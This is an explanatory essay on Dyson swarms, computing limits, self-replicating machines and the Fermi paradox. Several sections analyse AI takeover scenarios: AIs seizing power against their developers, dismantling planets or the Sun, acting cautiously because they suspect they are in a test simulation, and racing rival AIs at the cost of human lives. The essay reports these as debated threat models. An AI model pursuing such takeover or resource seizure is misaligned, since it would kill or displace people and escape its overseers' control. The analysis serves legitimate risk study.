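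But these limits are mostly queues and permits, and companies have other ways round them. Musk's AI company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis in 122 days, using its own gas turbines. Earth is also nowhere near the physical limit on waste heat. A million satellites at 120 kilowatts each would use 120 gigawatts, more than twice what all data centres draw today. Using that much power on Earth would release only a ten-thousandth of the heat needed to add 1 per cent to what the planet absorbs from the Sun.

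Starmind is also not evidence of whether an AI system would seek resources in space for its own purposes, because people chose the project and expect to profit from it. It doesn't test whether machines can sustain themselves with local materials either. Every chip, panel and radiator will come from factories on Earth, so the constellation has no closure apart from its sunlight. It can grow only as fast as people build and launch satellites, and it will disappear within years if they stop.

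SpaceX's description of Starmind as a first step towards "the Sun's full power" is only loosely true. The full constellation's 120 gigawatts would be less than a millionth of the power in the sunlight that reaches Earth, although its panels would have to catch several times 120 gigawatts of sunlight to supply it. The constellation's power would have to double about fifty times to match the Sun's output. Google's researchers think the dawn-dusk orbits have room for terawatts of computing, perhaps enough for the first five doublings. After that, the collectors would need to spread out around the Sun in a Dyson swarm.

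## What computers powered by most of the Sun's light would be like

Most people who imagine a Dyson swarm expect it to run computers. Computing needs energy, matter for hardware, and somewhere to release heat, and a swarm around the Sun could provide all three. Lasers could carry the results to Earth within minutes.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilisation has to process information to get what it wants, whether that is knowledge or happy minds, so the amount of computing it can do is a fair measure of what it can achieve. This measure suits an agent that wants to prove theorems much better than one that wants to look after forests.

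### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out a minimum energy for one basic step in computing. When a computer resets a bit to zero, whatever it held before, two possible states become one. The lost disorder has to reappear somewhere else, normally as heat. At temperature T, erasing one bit releases at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At about room temperature, this gives:

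- Energy per erased bit: 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 J
- Erasures at full solar luminosity: 3.8 × 10^26 W ÷ 2.9 × 10^-21 J ≈ 1.3 × 10^47 a second

Present chips are far from this limit. A 120-kilowatt rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do roughly 1.8 × 10^17 calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, using about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each. That is over 200 million times the minimum for one bit. But each calculation takes something like a thousand elementary steps, so each step uses a few hundred thousand times the minimum.

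The human brain uses about 20 watts. Computers that matched its efficiency could run 2 × 10^25 minds on the Sun's whole output. Moravec thought the Solar System's atoms could store about 50 billion times as many simulated people.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can avoid most erasing. It can keep every intermediate result, copy out the answer, and then run the calculation backwards to restore its original memory state. In principle, this method, called reversible computing, needs energy only to set up blank memory, write the answer and correct errors, so the limit of 10^47 erasures a second does not limit the number of useful steps. But Sandberg and colleagues conclude that even a civilisation with the most advanced technology physics allows would have to correct some errors, and would eventually run out of energy.

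### Dyson's shell and Bradbury's nest of shells

Dyson's *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960) was about living creatures, not computers. He calculated that population and industry growing at only 1 per cent a year would increase by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years. He suggested Jupiter as building material, though dismantling it would take as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. Spread around the Sun at twice Earth's distance, the planet's mass would make a layer two to three metres thick, with room for a habitat and its machinery. Dyson argued only that this might have happened around other stars, not that it would happen in our Solar System.

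Separate collectors, each in its own orbit around the Sun, avoid two problems with a solid shell: the Sun's gravity would crush it, and any push could set it drifting into the Sun.

Robert Bradbury, an American entrepreneur, proposed filling such a swarm with computers. Other writers had imagined a single computer the size of Jupiter. Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, objected that it would melt if it used a star's full power, and would waste much of its energy pumping coolant. The melting follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, because a body of Jupiter's size would have to reach about 18,000 K, three times the temperature of the Sun's surface, to radiate the Sun's whole output.

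Bradbury's alternative was a set of nested shells, which he called a Matrioshka brain after the Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs on sunlight and gives off heat, which powers the next shell. That shell gives off cooler heat, which powers the one after it, and so on outwards. In *Reversible computing & MBrains*, Bradbury places each shell as close to the Sun as its material can stand. The candidate materials range from titanium carbide to ordinary silicon.

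The outermost shell of a Matrioshka brain has to radiate as much power as the Sun emits, or the whole structure would keep getting hotter. The process would therefore repeat until the temperature difference that an engine needs ran out, not until all the energy was exhausted, as Big Think's *Why create a Matrioshka Brain* says.

Nesting also adds less than it seems to. Let L be the solar luminosity. A shell at temperature T₂ that receives heat at T₁ can turn at most 1 − T₂/T₁ of it into work, which pays for

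L/(k ln 2) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁)

erasures a second. Adding up all the shells cancels every temperature except the Sun's and the outermost shell's. In the ideal case, then, a single cold shell could do as much computing as the whole nest. With shells at 1,000, 300 and 100 K, the coldest would do about two-thirds of the work. The inner shells would still be useful for jobs that need quick replies.

### Close and hot, or far and cold

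A colder computer erases more bits per joule but needs a much larger radiator. Halving the temperature doubles the erasures from each joule, but each square metre of radiator then sheds only a sixteenth as much heat, so it supports an eighth as many erasures. The figures in the table are for a single black shell that uses all the Sun's light, assuming no losses in turning that light into work.

| Shell temperature | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Erasures a second | Time for light to cross the shell | Mass available per m² from all of Mercury |
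|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.16 | 4 × 10^46 | 2.6 minutes | 49 kg |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 1.3 × 10^47 | 29 minutes | 400 g |
| 100 K | 15.5 | 4 × 10^47 | 4.3 hours | 5 g |
| 30 K | 170 | 1.3 × 10^48 | 2 days | 0.04 g |

Running the computers at 30 K instead of 300 K gives ten times as much computing but takes 10,000 times as much area. Builders short of material would therefore stay close to the Sun and run their computers hot, and move outwards only if energy became scarcer than matter.

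Distance would also delay communication, since a signal would take 29 minutes to cross the 300 K shell. In that time, a processor running at a billion steps a second would complete 1.7 trillion steps. Moravec pointed out that faster thought makes fixed places seem farther apart. The crossing would feel like more than 50 years to a mind that ran a million times faster than a person's.

A swarm would therefore work more like many separate computers exchanging slow messages than like one mind. Sandberg and colleagues note that how much this matters depends on the goal. Running a billion independent simulations needs hardly any messages between distant parts, while a calculation in which every step depends on the whole previous state would spend nearly all its time waiting for messages. Bradbury accepted in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail* (1999) that a larger brain thinks more slowly, and that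 size brings "diminishing returns on investment".

### Taking Mercury apart

The most detailed plan for building a swarm comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, who wanted enough power to launch probes to other galaxies. They would take Mercury apart and use the first collectors to power the mining for the next:

1. Robots build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
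2. A tenth of the power runs mass drivers, magnetic tracks that throw material into space. The rest goes into processing the material or is lost.
3. Half the material becomes collectors orbiting the Sun. Making them and moving them into place takes five years.
4. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, with an overall efficiency of one-third, and the mass drivers throw up more material.

Sunlight near Mercury delivers about 9,100 watts per square metre, and a square kilometre of collectors there supplies 3 gigawatts. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes 9 million joules, so a tenth of that power lifts 34 kilograms a second. Half of this material becomes collectors, which weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. One square kilometre of collectors therefore lifts enough material in a year for about 140 more square kilometres.

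The five-year wait would lengthen the swarm's doubling time from two days to about eight months. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. Under their assumption, the final loads would need another five years to become working collectors.

They argue that the details matter little, because exponential growth would complete the swarm in a few cycles as long as each cycle supplies enough energy for the next. The size of the first solar array does matter little, but some limits become tighter as the swarm grows. In the last four years of the plan, the mass drivers would have to launch more than a trillion tonnes a second. They don't explain how the mines, mass drivers and factories would multiply fast enough.

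Heat is an even harder limit. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, points out that if the Sun's full power became heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. No known solid survives much above 4,000 K. If lifting the rock releases as much heat on the planet as the energy it stores in the rock, disassembling Mercury would take about 50 years with the surface at 4,000 K, 840 years at 2,000 K and 13,000 years at 1,000 K. Even 1,000 K would be difficult for ordinary machines.

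Lighter collectors would avoid most of the problem. At ten grams per square metre, a complete swarm at Mercury's distance would need only about an 800th of the planet's mass. Lifting that much would take under 30 years if the surface were at 1,000 K. The asteroid belt could supply this swarm instead, and its scattered bodies could shed heat more easily than Mercury. Sandberg later preferred thin foil, which he thought would require only the largest asteroids. But the foil only gathers light, and the computers and radiators would add a lot of mass.

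*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* recommends manufacturing collectors on Mars because it is easier to reach than Mercury and its surface is less harsh. But collectors that stay near Mars would receive weaker sunlight, so they would need 23 times the area of collectors near Mercury according to the paper, or about 15 times according to the inverse-square law at the planets' average distances.

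### The Sun as raw material

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that the Sun's mass is a more valuable resource than its light. The Sun contains nearly all the matter within four light years. Her argument relies on reversible computing, which would let a machine do a lot of computation with little power, so it would be limited mainly by how much matter and energy it was made of. Taylor expects a sufficiently advanced AI to turn at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into computers and other machines within 10,000 years.

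In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second if all its mass-energy were used for computation. That is thousands of times the number of bit erasures per second that the Sun's whole output could power at room temperature. Lloyd's ideal computer would be a plasma at around a billion degrees. His figure is a physical upper limit, and nobody has a design that comes near it.

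Getting the matter out would also be difficult. Pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity would take roughly as much energy as it emits in 20 million years, so finishing in 10,000 years would need about 2,000 times its present power. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions pulling hydrogen out of the star and fusing it in purpose-built reactors as a possible source of that power. Fusing one kilogram of hydrogen would yield enough energy to lift about 3,000 kilograms off the Sun's surface. But even if only a tenth of the power ended up as waste heat, the machinery would shine 200 times as brightly as the Sun does now.

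Taylor adds that machines should begin early, because they could rebuild a computer later but could never recover escaped sunlight. This is a weak reason to hurry if mass matters most. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a typical star loses about 0.07 per cent of its mass as light over its life, and the Sun loses less than a billionth in 10,000 years. A machine that needed the Sun's matter could wait a very long time and still get almost all of it.

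### Growing inwards instead

Perhaps advanced machines would have little use for a swarm, because they would gain more from improving their computers than from building more of them. Moravec expected machines to use matter more finely after they had spread. The futurist John Smart went further in his 2012 transcension hypothesis, proposing that advanced civilisations make their computing ever smaller, denser and more efficient until they end up in something like a black hole. They would never fill the galaxy, because working at ever smaller scales would suit them better than expanding outward.

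Economically, a machine trying to increase its computing power should choose whichever investment doubles it fastest. Chip efficiency has doubled roughly every two or three years with little extra material. A colony at another star might take centuries to return the investment, and would then be too far away to help a fast-thinking mind with anything urgent. Supporters of this view also question the appeal of empty territory, since nobody has filled Antarctica.

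The argument is persuasive about what to do first but much less so about what to do later, because known physics limits how efficient ordinary computers can become, while their power supply can grow much further. Blackwell's efficiency could double at most 28 times before each calculation used as little energy as erasing one bit. At one doubling every two and a half years, that would take about 70 years. Data centres draw about 50 gigawatts, so their power supply could double almost 53 times before it reached the Sun's full output.

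A machine can seek both more power and greater efficiency. Total computing is power multiplied by efficiency, so better chips make each new solar collector more valuable, as does the theorem-proving agent's better software. This fits experience so far, since data centres use more electricity every year even though AI chips have improved greatly. Greater efficiency lowers demand for power only when the amount of work is fixed, or grows more slowly than the efficiency.

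Reversible computing is the best argument that machines will stay small, because it has no known minimum energy per step. But a reversible computer saves energy by keeping intermediate results, which takes memory, and memory takes matter. When it runs out of blank memory, it has to erase some or build more. So a machine that needed very little energy could still have a reason to mine asteroids. Taylor's argument for taking the Sun apart starts from this kind of computer.

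New physics could change the answer, as Smart hopes. Without it, machines would probably improve their chips for some decades and then grow most easily by gathering more sunlight and metal.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. The radiation left over from the Big Bang, which fills space, is now at about 2.7 K. The expansion of the universe will cool it to about 3 × 10^-30 K in some 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. Refrigerating computers now would not give the same gain, because running the refrigerator would use up the energy saved.

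Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced civilisations might gather material early and then sleep until the universe is cold. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. By their estimate, the mass-energy of Earth could then power more computing than burning the whole observable universe would today. Machines that waited for the universe to cool to a more practical 10^-8 K would start in about 270 billion years and get roughly 300 million times as much computing from the same energy.

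An ordinary investor would reject such a delay, because even a 10^30-fold gain after 1.4 trillion years is not worth the wait at any discount rate above about five billionths of one per cent a year. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a mind that can switch itself off would experience the wait as an instant. Such a mind would avoid boredom, but a rival or an accident could still destroy it while it was off. They assume a mature civilisation could make that risk very small.

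The physics is also open to question. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that a computer does not have to send its disorder into the background radiation. It can put it into any nearby matter that is not already as disordered as it could be. Take a hot rock and a cold one. An engine running between them can power the erasure of bits and pass the disorder to the cold rock until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

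N = (S_max − S) ÷ (k ln 2)

where S is the rocks' disorder, or entropy, at the start and S_max is the most they could have with the same total energy. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the formula, so waiting gains nothing.

Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting helps, but only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it all to one temperature. If this matter is then ten times as hot as the sky, by their formula, using the temperature difference at once would erase 6.7 units of bits. Using it only once the matter was a hundred times as hot as the sky would erase 94. Even then, a civilisation with some spare matter could build a large insulated box, trap today's background radiation inside, and use that radiation as it would a cold rock. The cooling sky therefore gives it another reason to collect matter, including matter that seems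 useless.

The rebuttal is convincing about idle matter, although Bennett and colleagues warn that their simple model may not hold in the real expanding universe. The case against waiting is even simpler for sunlight. The Sun shines whether or not anyone collects its light, and light that has escaped into space is too spread out to be worth collecting, so machines that stayed dormant through the Sun's lifetime would lose it. Both sides of the dispute expect expansion to come early, since even the sleepers in the aestivation hypothesis begin by seizing as much matter as they can.

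## Whether abundance in space would spare the Earth

If nearly all the energy and huge amounts of unused rock lie beyond Earth, advanced machines might leave and let people keep the planet. In an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky attributes this view to "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, members of a loose movement that wants AI to develop faster. Schmidhuber holds a gentler version, in which machines would have little interest in people and no wish to harm them.

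### Frogs, politicians and ants

Schmidhuber told BCG that beings are mostly interested in others like themselves, because those are the ones they can work with or compete against. He gave politicians and frogs as examples, and he expects superintelligent systems to be interested mainly in one another too. He added that people are much cleverer than ants but don't set out to kill them, and that ants are still everywhere.

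Self-replicating machines could harm people without meaning to, as builders do to ants when they pour concrete over nests without looking. Ants do well anyway because they are small, breed quickly and can live in the cracks of a pavement. Large animals need more room and have done much worse. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total mass of wild land mammals is about a seventh of what it was before people helped to wipe out most of the biggest species. People need farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures, so in this respect they are more like large mammals than ants.

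### How long curiosity lasts

Schmidhuber also expects curious machines to protect life. In his 2024 talk, he said that AI scientists would be "super interested" in how they emerged from civilisation. The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* reports that he compared training an AI to raising a child whose parents punish them for burning ants with a lens. He admitted that nobody can prove that an AI or a child will always do the right thing.

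Schmidhuber's own account of curiosity suggests that the protection might not last. His curious systems earn rewards for learning something new, and he accepted in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* that AIs would lose interest in life once they understood it. They might also need few living people to study, since a biologist can learn a great deal about a species from a few captive animals, or from dead ones. Curiosity is therefore a poor guarantee that eight billion people could go on living as they like.

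Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider an AI whose only goal is to find simple explanations for what it observes. Human science and art would give it plenty to explain, but it could supply itself much faster by building devices that turn a short random "seed" into a long stream of apparent noise, then reveal the seed. A 128-bit seed can generate a gigabyte of such noise, so each time the AI learned a seed, it would replace eight billion puzzling bits with 128 bits and a short program. Yudkowsky put this to Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009.

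The objection holds for an AI with only that goal. An AI with several goals might see as little value in the trick as a person would, but then people's safety would depend on its other goals. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber asked which values are good and answered that "the survivors will define this in hindsight". That answer fits his argument from selection, but it gives little reassurance to anyone who might not survive.

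### $77 from a billionaire

Yudkowsky's main reply to the accelerationists is that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily spare the Earth just because it would lose little by doing so. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors, leaving a gap so that sunlight still reached Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of the roughly $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, is $77. Arnault would hardly notice losing that amount, but he still wouldn't give it to everyone who asked.

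Whether Arnault spends $77 on a biscuit depends on whether he wants to and has little to do with his wealth, since someone with far less money could also buy one. Yudkowsky does not claim that Arnault is mean. Giving money away at random would not help much, because Arnault could make only about 2.2 billion gifts of $77 before he ran out, and there are far more possible things to spend the money on. Similarly, an agent that gains nothing from a living Earth has no reason to give up even a tiny share of its resources to keep one.

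Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did care about people could look after them even if the Solar System were small. Eight billion human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

His logic is sound, but his figure for what a machine would give up by sparing Earth's sunlight is only a rough guide, and it is too high while the swarm is still growing. The machine would run short of material for collectors long before it ran short of sunlight, so for a long time it could place each new collector where it did not shade Earth and lose almost nothing.

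A finished swarm would have to protect Earth from its waste heat as well as leave a gap for sunlight. If the collectors orbited closer to the Sun than Earth does and gave off their heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much infrared light from them as it now receives in sunlight. By the same energy balance that sets the limit on waste heat, it would warm by more than 60 K. To prevent this, the machines would have to turn their radiators away from Earth or shield it. This should take only a small share of the resources of anyone who can build a swarm, but it would have to be done deliberately.

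Yudkowsky's figure for what a machine would give up by sparing Earth also leaves out the planet's matter. Earth's share of the planets' total mass is about five million times its share of the Sun's light. A machine trying to use all available matter would therefore give up far more than his figure implies.

Earth would be slow to mine, however. Taking it apart against its own gravity would need about a week of the Sun's full output. Even with the surface glowing at 4,000 K, waste heat would stretch the work to over a thousand years, compared with 50 for Mercury. Asteroids would be easier to mine than either planet, so machines would have good reason to leave Earth's interior until late.

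### What comparative advantage leaves out

Perhaps people could pay for their sunlight by trading with the machines. The economist David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In an example from Yudkowsky, the imaginary country of Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania, also imaginary, needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and makes its own, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

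This compares trading with leaving each other alone, but doesn't consider whether Freedonia would do even better by taking Sylvania's land. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates the difference with an example. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10.

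But the AI could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used. If taking that energy used less than 9,990 joules, the AI would gain more from theft than from trade.

Yudkowsky gives the historical example of horses, which could still pull carts after cars arrived. But their work was often no longer worth the price of their hay, and many went to slaughter. He also points out that Europeans could gain more from Native Americans' land than from their labour. Europeans profited from both, though, buying furs from Native Americans for centuries while taking their land.

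People would face a similar problem with farmland. The world has roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that area at 25 per cent efficiency would generate about 95 kilowatts on average. Computers as efficient as the human brain could run nearly 5,000 minds on that power, so few people could earn enough to outbid those minds for the land.

Unlike horses, people can own land. Landowners could rent part of their land to machines and live comfortably on the income, even if they did no work that a machine would pay for. This would require the machines to respect property, or someone able to make them do so, and Ricardo's law doesn't ensure either condition.

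Trade might also end because people had nothing useful to offer machines. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* estimates that a colony of ants could clean a small cafeteria floor for about $5 a day, which is probably cheaper than a human cleaner. One obstacle is that nobody can explain the job to the ants. People and AIs can already talk to each other, so they should be able to trade for much longer, but people's work might still not be worth buying.

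### Whether slight concern would be enough

The best answer to Yudkowsky is to accept his logic but question whether a powerful AI would care so little about humans. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, made this argument a year before Yudkowsky's essay, in response to Soares's 2023 essay *But why would the AI kill us?*

Soares argued that an indifferent AI would use both the Sun and the biosphere, since it would not have to choose between them. He recalled that burning the life on a square metre of Earth yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. That is about right for land, where the biomass holds roughly nine days' worth, but an AI could collect it only once. His second reason was that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them might be easier than watching them forever.

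Christiano replied that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. With so little to gain, even a very weak preference about people would decide whether it did so. Most human societies would spend a trillionth of their resources, about $100 a year for the whole world, on all sorts of things, including the welfare of people they hardly care about. By the same measure, Yudkowsky's fraction comes to about $45,000 a year, and people spend billions of dollars a year on nature reserves. Shulman agreed with Christiano and, in answer to Soares's second point, argued that several superintelligent police officers for every person would not use much energy compared with the food people eat.

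Abundance in space reduces how much an AI would have to care about the Earth to spare it, though it cannot make the AI care. If an AI had only Earth's sunlight, just keeping people's bodies running would take one part in 200,000 of its energy. If it had the whole Sun's output, it could leave Earth all of its sunlight by giving up a far smaller fraction.

An agent that cares slightly about Earth will spare it only if it values Earth's survival more than the resources it would give up. Suppose the agent values the fraction of the Sun's output it captures, from 0 to 1, and adds a bonus w if Earth survives. It will leave a gap for Earth's sunlight only if w is greater than 4.5 × 10^-10, the fraction it would lose by doing so. *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"* objects that an agent can prefer people to survive and still spend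 nothing on them, because it always has a slightly better use for its resources. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts that this can happen, but by slight concern he means a willingness to actually give up a small amount of resources.

A cautious AI might leave the gap even if it didn't care about humans. It might suspect that its makers were testing it in a simulation, or that it would one day meet a more powerful civilisation that would judge it by how it had treated humans. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1 per cent of its resources this way, the expected loss would be 10^-8 of its resources, over 20 times what it would give up by leaving the gap. Soares accepts that an AI might preserve people's brains to sell them to aliens. But such tiny probabilities can justify almost any choice, including filling the gap, because an AI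 could just as easily imagine a judge who disliked waste.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates how likely these motives are, considering only cases where AIs have seized nearly all power against their developers' intentions. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have some small motive to keep people alive, and about a 70 per cent chance that it would be enough to save most people from industrial expansion. One reader replied with an estimate of 10 to 15 per cent for any such motive. None of these figures is based on measurement, because nobody has observed a system with this much power.

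An AI that cared only weakly about people might also save them without saving Earth. Greenblatt thinks preserving the planet would probably take less than a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people in shelters while industry boiled the oceans would take less, and storing them as digital copies might take only a trillionth. An AI that cared just enough to give up the smallest of these shares would choose the copies. Soares worries that an AI might care about something only roughly like people and replace them with a version it preferred.

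### While Earth is still the nearest mine

All these estimates are for a machine that can already use most of the Sun's light. At first it would have only Earth's mines, power stations and factories, and more metal would be easier to get here than from an asteroid. Christiano therefore considers a ruined climate much more plausible and much more important than a blocked Sun.

Protecting Earth at this stage mainly delays industrial growth. Suppose industry doubles every year on Earth and every 18 months in space, and can move into space at any time. If it is limited to keep Earth habitable, it stops growing on Earth at 64 times today's energy use, when its waste heat has warmed the surface by about 0.7 K. Without that limit, it continues growing on Earth to 4,600 times today's energy use, when the planet could begin to lose its water.

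The careful industry leaves Earth about six years earlier, but with a base only a seventieth as large. It needs about nine years in space to grow seventyfold, so it reaches any later size three years late. If industry could double as fast in space as on Earth, there would be no delay.

Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by something "more like a month than a year", and Greenblatt's estimate is similar. Whether even three years matters depends on what the machine wants:

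| What the machine wants | What a three-year delay costs it |
|---|---|
| As much as possible of the light the Sun will emit in its remaining five billion years | 6 × 10^-10 of the total |
| Early results, with a discount rate of 10% a year | 25% of their value |
| To keep up with a rival that does not wait | It is a quarter of the rival's size while both are growing |

Leaving a gap in a swarm of solar collectors so that sunlight could reach Earth for the next five billion years would lose as much light as starting the swarm 27 months late. A machine that had no rivals and valued future energy as much as present energy would give up about the same by doing either. Slight concern for Earth could be enough for it to accept both losses.

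In a race, the same delay could decide who wins. A delay of even a month would leave the careful machine about 4 per cent smaller than its rival, a loss nearly a hundred million times larger than the loss from leaving the gap. Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover, because each system might have to grow quickly or seize people's resources to avoid losing. If the rivals could agree on a limit and check that everyone kept to it, the loss would again be almost nothing.

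John Clark Levin disagrees with Greenblatt partly because he expects people to fight back. He thinks industry is unlikely to kill people merely as a side effect, because they would first have to lose all their power almost instantly. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Greenblatt estimates that about half of all people would die on average after such a takeover, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction, though he calls his notes low-effort and very speculative.

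### What the machines would have to value

The size of the Solar System supports some conclusions directly, but it cannot determine whether machines would spare Earth:

| Conclusion | What it needs besides the resource figures |
|---|---|
| An industry that grows to thousands of times today's size would do most of its work off Earth | Nothing about how machines value people |
| A patient machine with no rivals could spare Earth's sunlight very cheaply | Nothing about how machines value people |
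| Machines will leave Earth habitable | Whoever controls them values that more than the cost, including any delay |
| Machines will use Earth up | They value it less than the cost, and nobody stops them |
| Machines will protect people's way of life | They care about people as they are, which copies or a few specimens would not satisfy |

Whether Earth is spared may depend on people's values rather than the machines' own. Even obedient machines could wreck Earth if their owners were competing and none of them had to pay for the heat their machines released. But the owners would live on Earth or have families who did, so they would have a much stronger reason than a machine to agree on a limit.

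## What the absence of visible machine civilisations shows

If self-replicating machines spread wherever somebody can build them, some should have reached the Solar System long ago. By Ellery's figures, stars in the part of the Galaxy best suited to life are on average at least a billion years older than the Sun, so other civilisations could have arisen long before ours. Yet astronomers have found no sign of such machines. Either these civilisations are very rare, or something usually keeps their machines from spreading and might also limit the spread of machines built on Earth.

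This puzzle is the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. The astrophysicist Michael Hart turned it into an argument in 1975. According to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*, he calculated that settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or two million years if each colony took time to establish itself.

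### Tipler's single probe

In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler replaced Hart's settlers with self-replicating machines. Tipler (1981), in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of his paper, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A species that can send radio signals between stars has rockets at least as good as ours. Within about a century it will also have a self-replicating machine with human-level intelligence.
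2. It launches one of these machines on a chemical rocket, which reaches a nearby star in 10,000 to 100,000 years.
3. The machine copies itself from asteroids and comets, and the copies go on to other stars.
4. Even at this speed, they reach every star in the Galaxy within about 300 million years, some 2 per cent of the Galaxy's age.
5. No such machine is here, so no such species has arisen in the Galaxy.

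Better rockets would make the expansion much faster. If the stars are five light years apart, a probe travelling at 5 per cent of the speed of light would take 100 years to reach the next one. With another 100 years for copying at each stop, the machines would cross the Galaxy in about four million years. Tipler put the initial cost at about three billion dollars, a tenth of the Apollo programme, because the machines would build everything else themselves. The machines would also keep spreading if their makers died out.

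He argued that almost any reason to send radio signals is an even better reason to send a probe. A probe doesn't have to guess which frequency its audience is using. If all else failed, it could put a thousand-mile "Drink Coca-Cola" sign into orbit around their planet.

Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) points out that only one civilisation has to launch a probe. Schmidhuber's selection argument works the same way.

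Tipler's last step is open to doubt. He expected old visitors to have left the asteroid belt full of debris, but he admitted that advanced beings could hide if they wanted to. *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985) calls the reasoning a "sophism". Robert Freitas, who helped design NASA's lunar factory, had pointed out in 1983 that nobody had mapped the Solar System in enough detail to rule out probes.

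### Sagan and Newman's reply

The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman were the first to question how fast the expansion would be. In 1981, they modelled settlers who spread through the Galaxy as a gas diffuses, wandering instead of heading steadily outwards. The astronomer Frank Drake explains that the edge of the settled region would then move much more slowly than the ships, so filling the Galaxy would take about as long as the Galaxy has existed. Ellery answers that such models describe colonists, whereas probes would explore every star within reach.

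In 1983, Sagan and Newman considered machines that copy themselves without limit, which would not stop at one copy per star. By Ellery's account, they estimated that such machines would consume the Galaxy within about 150 generations and then start consuming one another. That number is plausible, because a 100-tonne factory would need only about 120 doublings to match the mass of all the Galaxy's stars. Sagan and Newman concluded that a prudent civilisation would never release such machines and would try to stop anyone else from doing so.

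Tipler had already suggested several answers to the fear of losing control of the machines. Designers could build the controls so deeply into the program that a copy without them would not work. Colonies could destroy any machine that escaped, or the makers could accept it as an intelligent being with a right to its freedom. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, adds that a species' biological descendants will also change beyond recognition, so the species would have as much reason to fear them as to fear its machines.

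Ellery would prevent runaway growth by limiting the number of generations. By his formula, 24 generations with two offspring per machine would produce 424 billion machines, enough for every star in the Galaxy. But 24 generations could cross the Galaxy only if journeys averaged about 4,000 light years, each taking 40,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light. With five-light-year journeys, reaching the farthest stars could take 20,000 generations, and a limit that high would not prevent runaway growth. The limit would also have to be extremely reliable, because even if it failed only once in a trillion copies, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the 424 billion machines could multiply without limit.

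Sagan and Newman are right that releasing self-replicating machines would be dangerous. Prudence is a less convincing explanation for why we see none, because every civilisation, and every group within it that could launch a probe, would have to remain prudent. Careful civilisations might police reckless ones, but doing so throughout the Galaxy would probably require machines near every star.

### Ellery's restatement

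People who expect to find other civilisations often appeal to the Copernican principle, which holds that our place in the Universe is not special. Ellery uses the same principle to argue that no other technological species exist. People are close to building self-replicating machines, he says, so any other technological species would build them too, yet there is no evidence of such machines.

The argument depends on how close people are to building self-replicating machines. Ellery's group has built working motors, but nobody has made a machine that can copy itself from ore. Even if people were only a decade away, that would not show that other species had built one. If civilisations usually failed just before building one, Earth would look the same as it does now.

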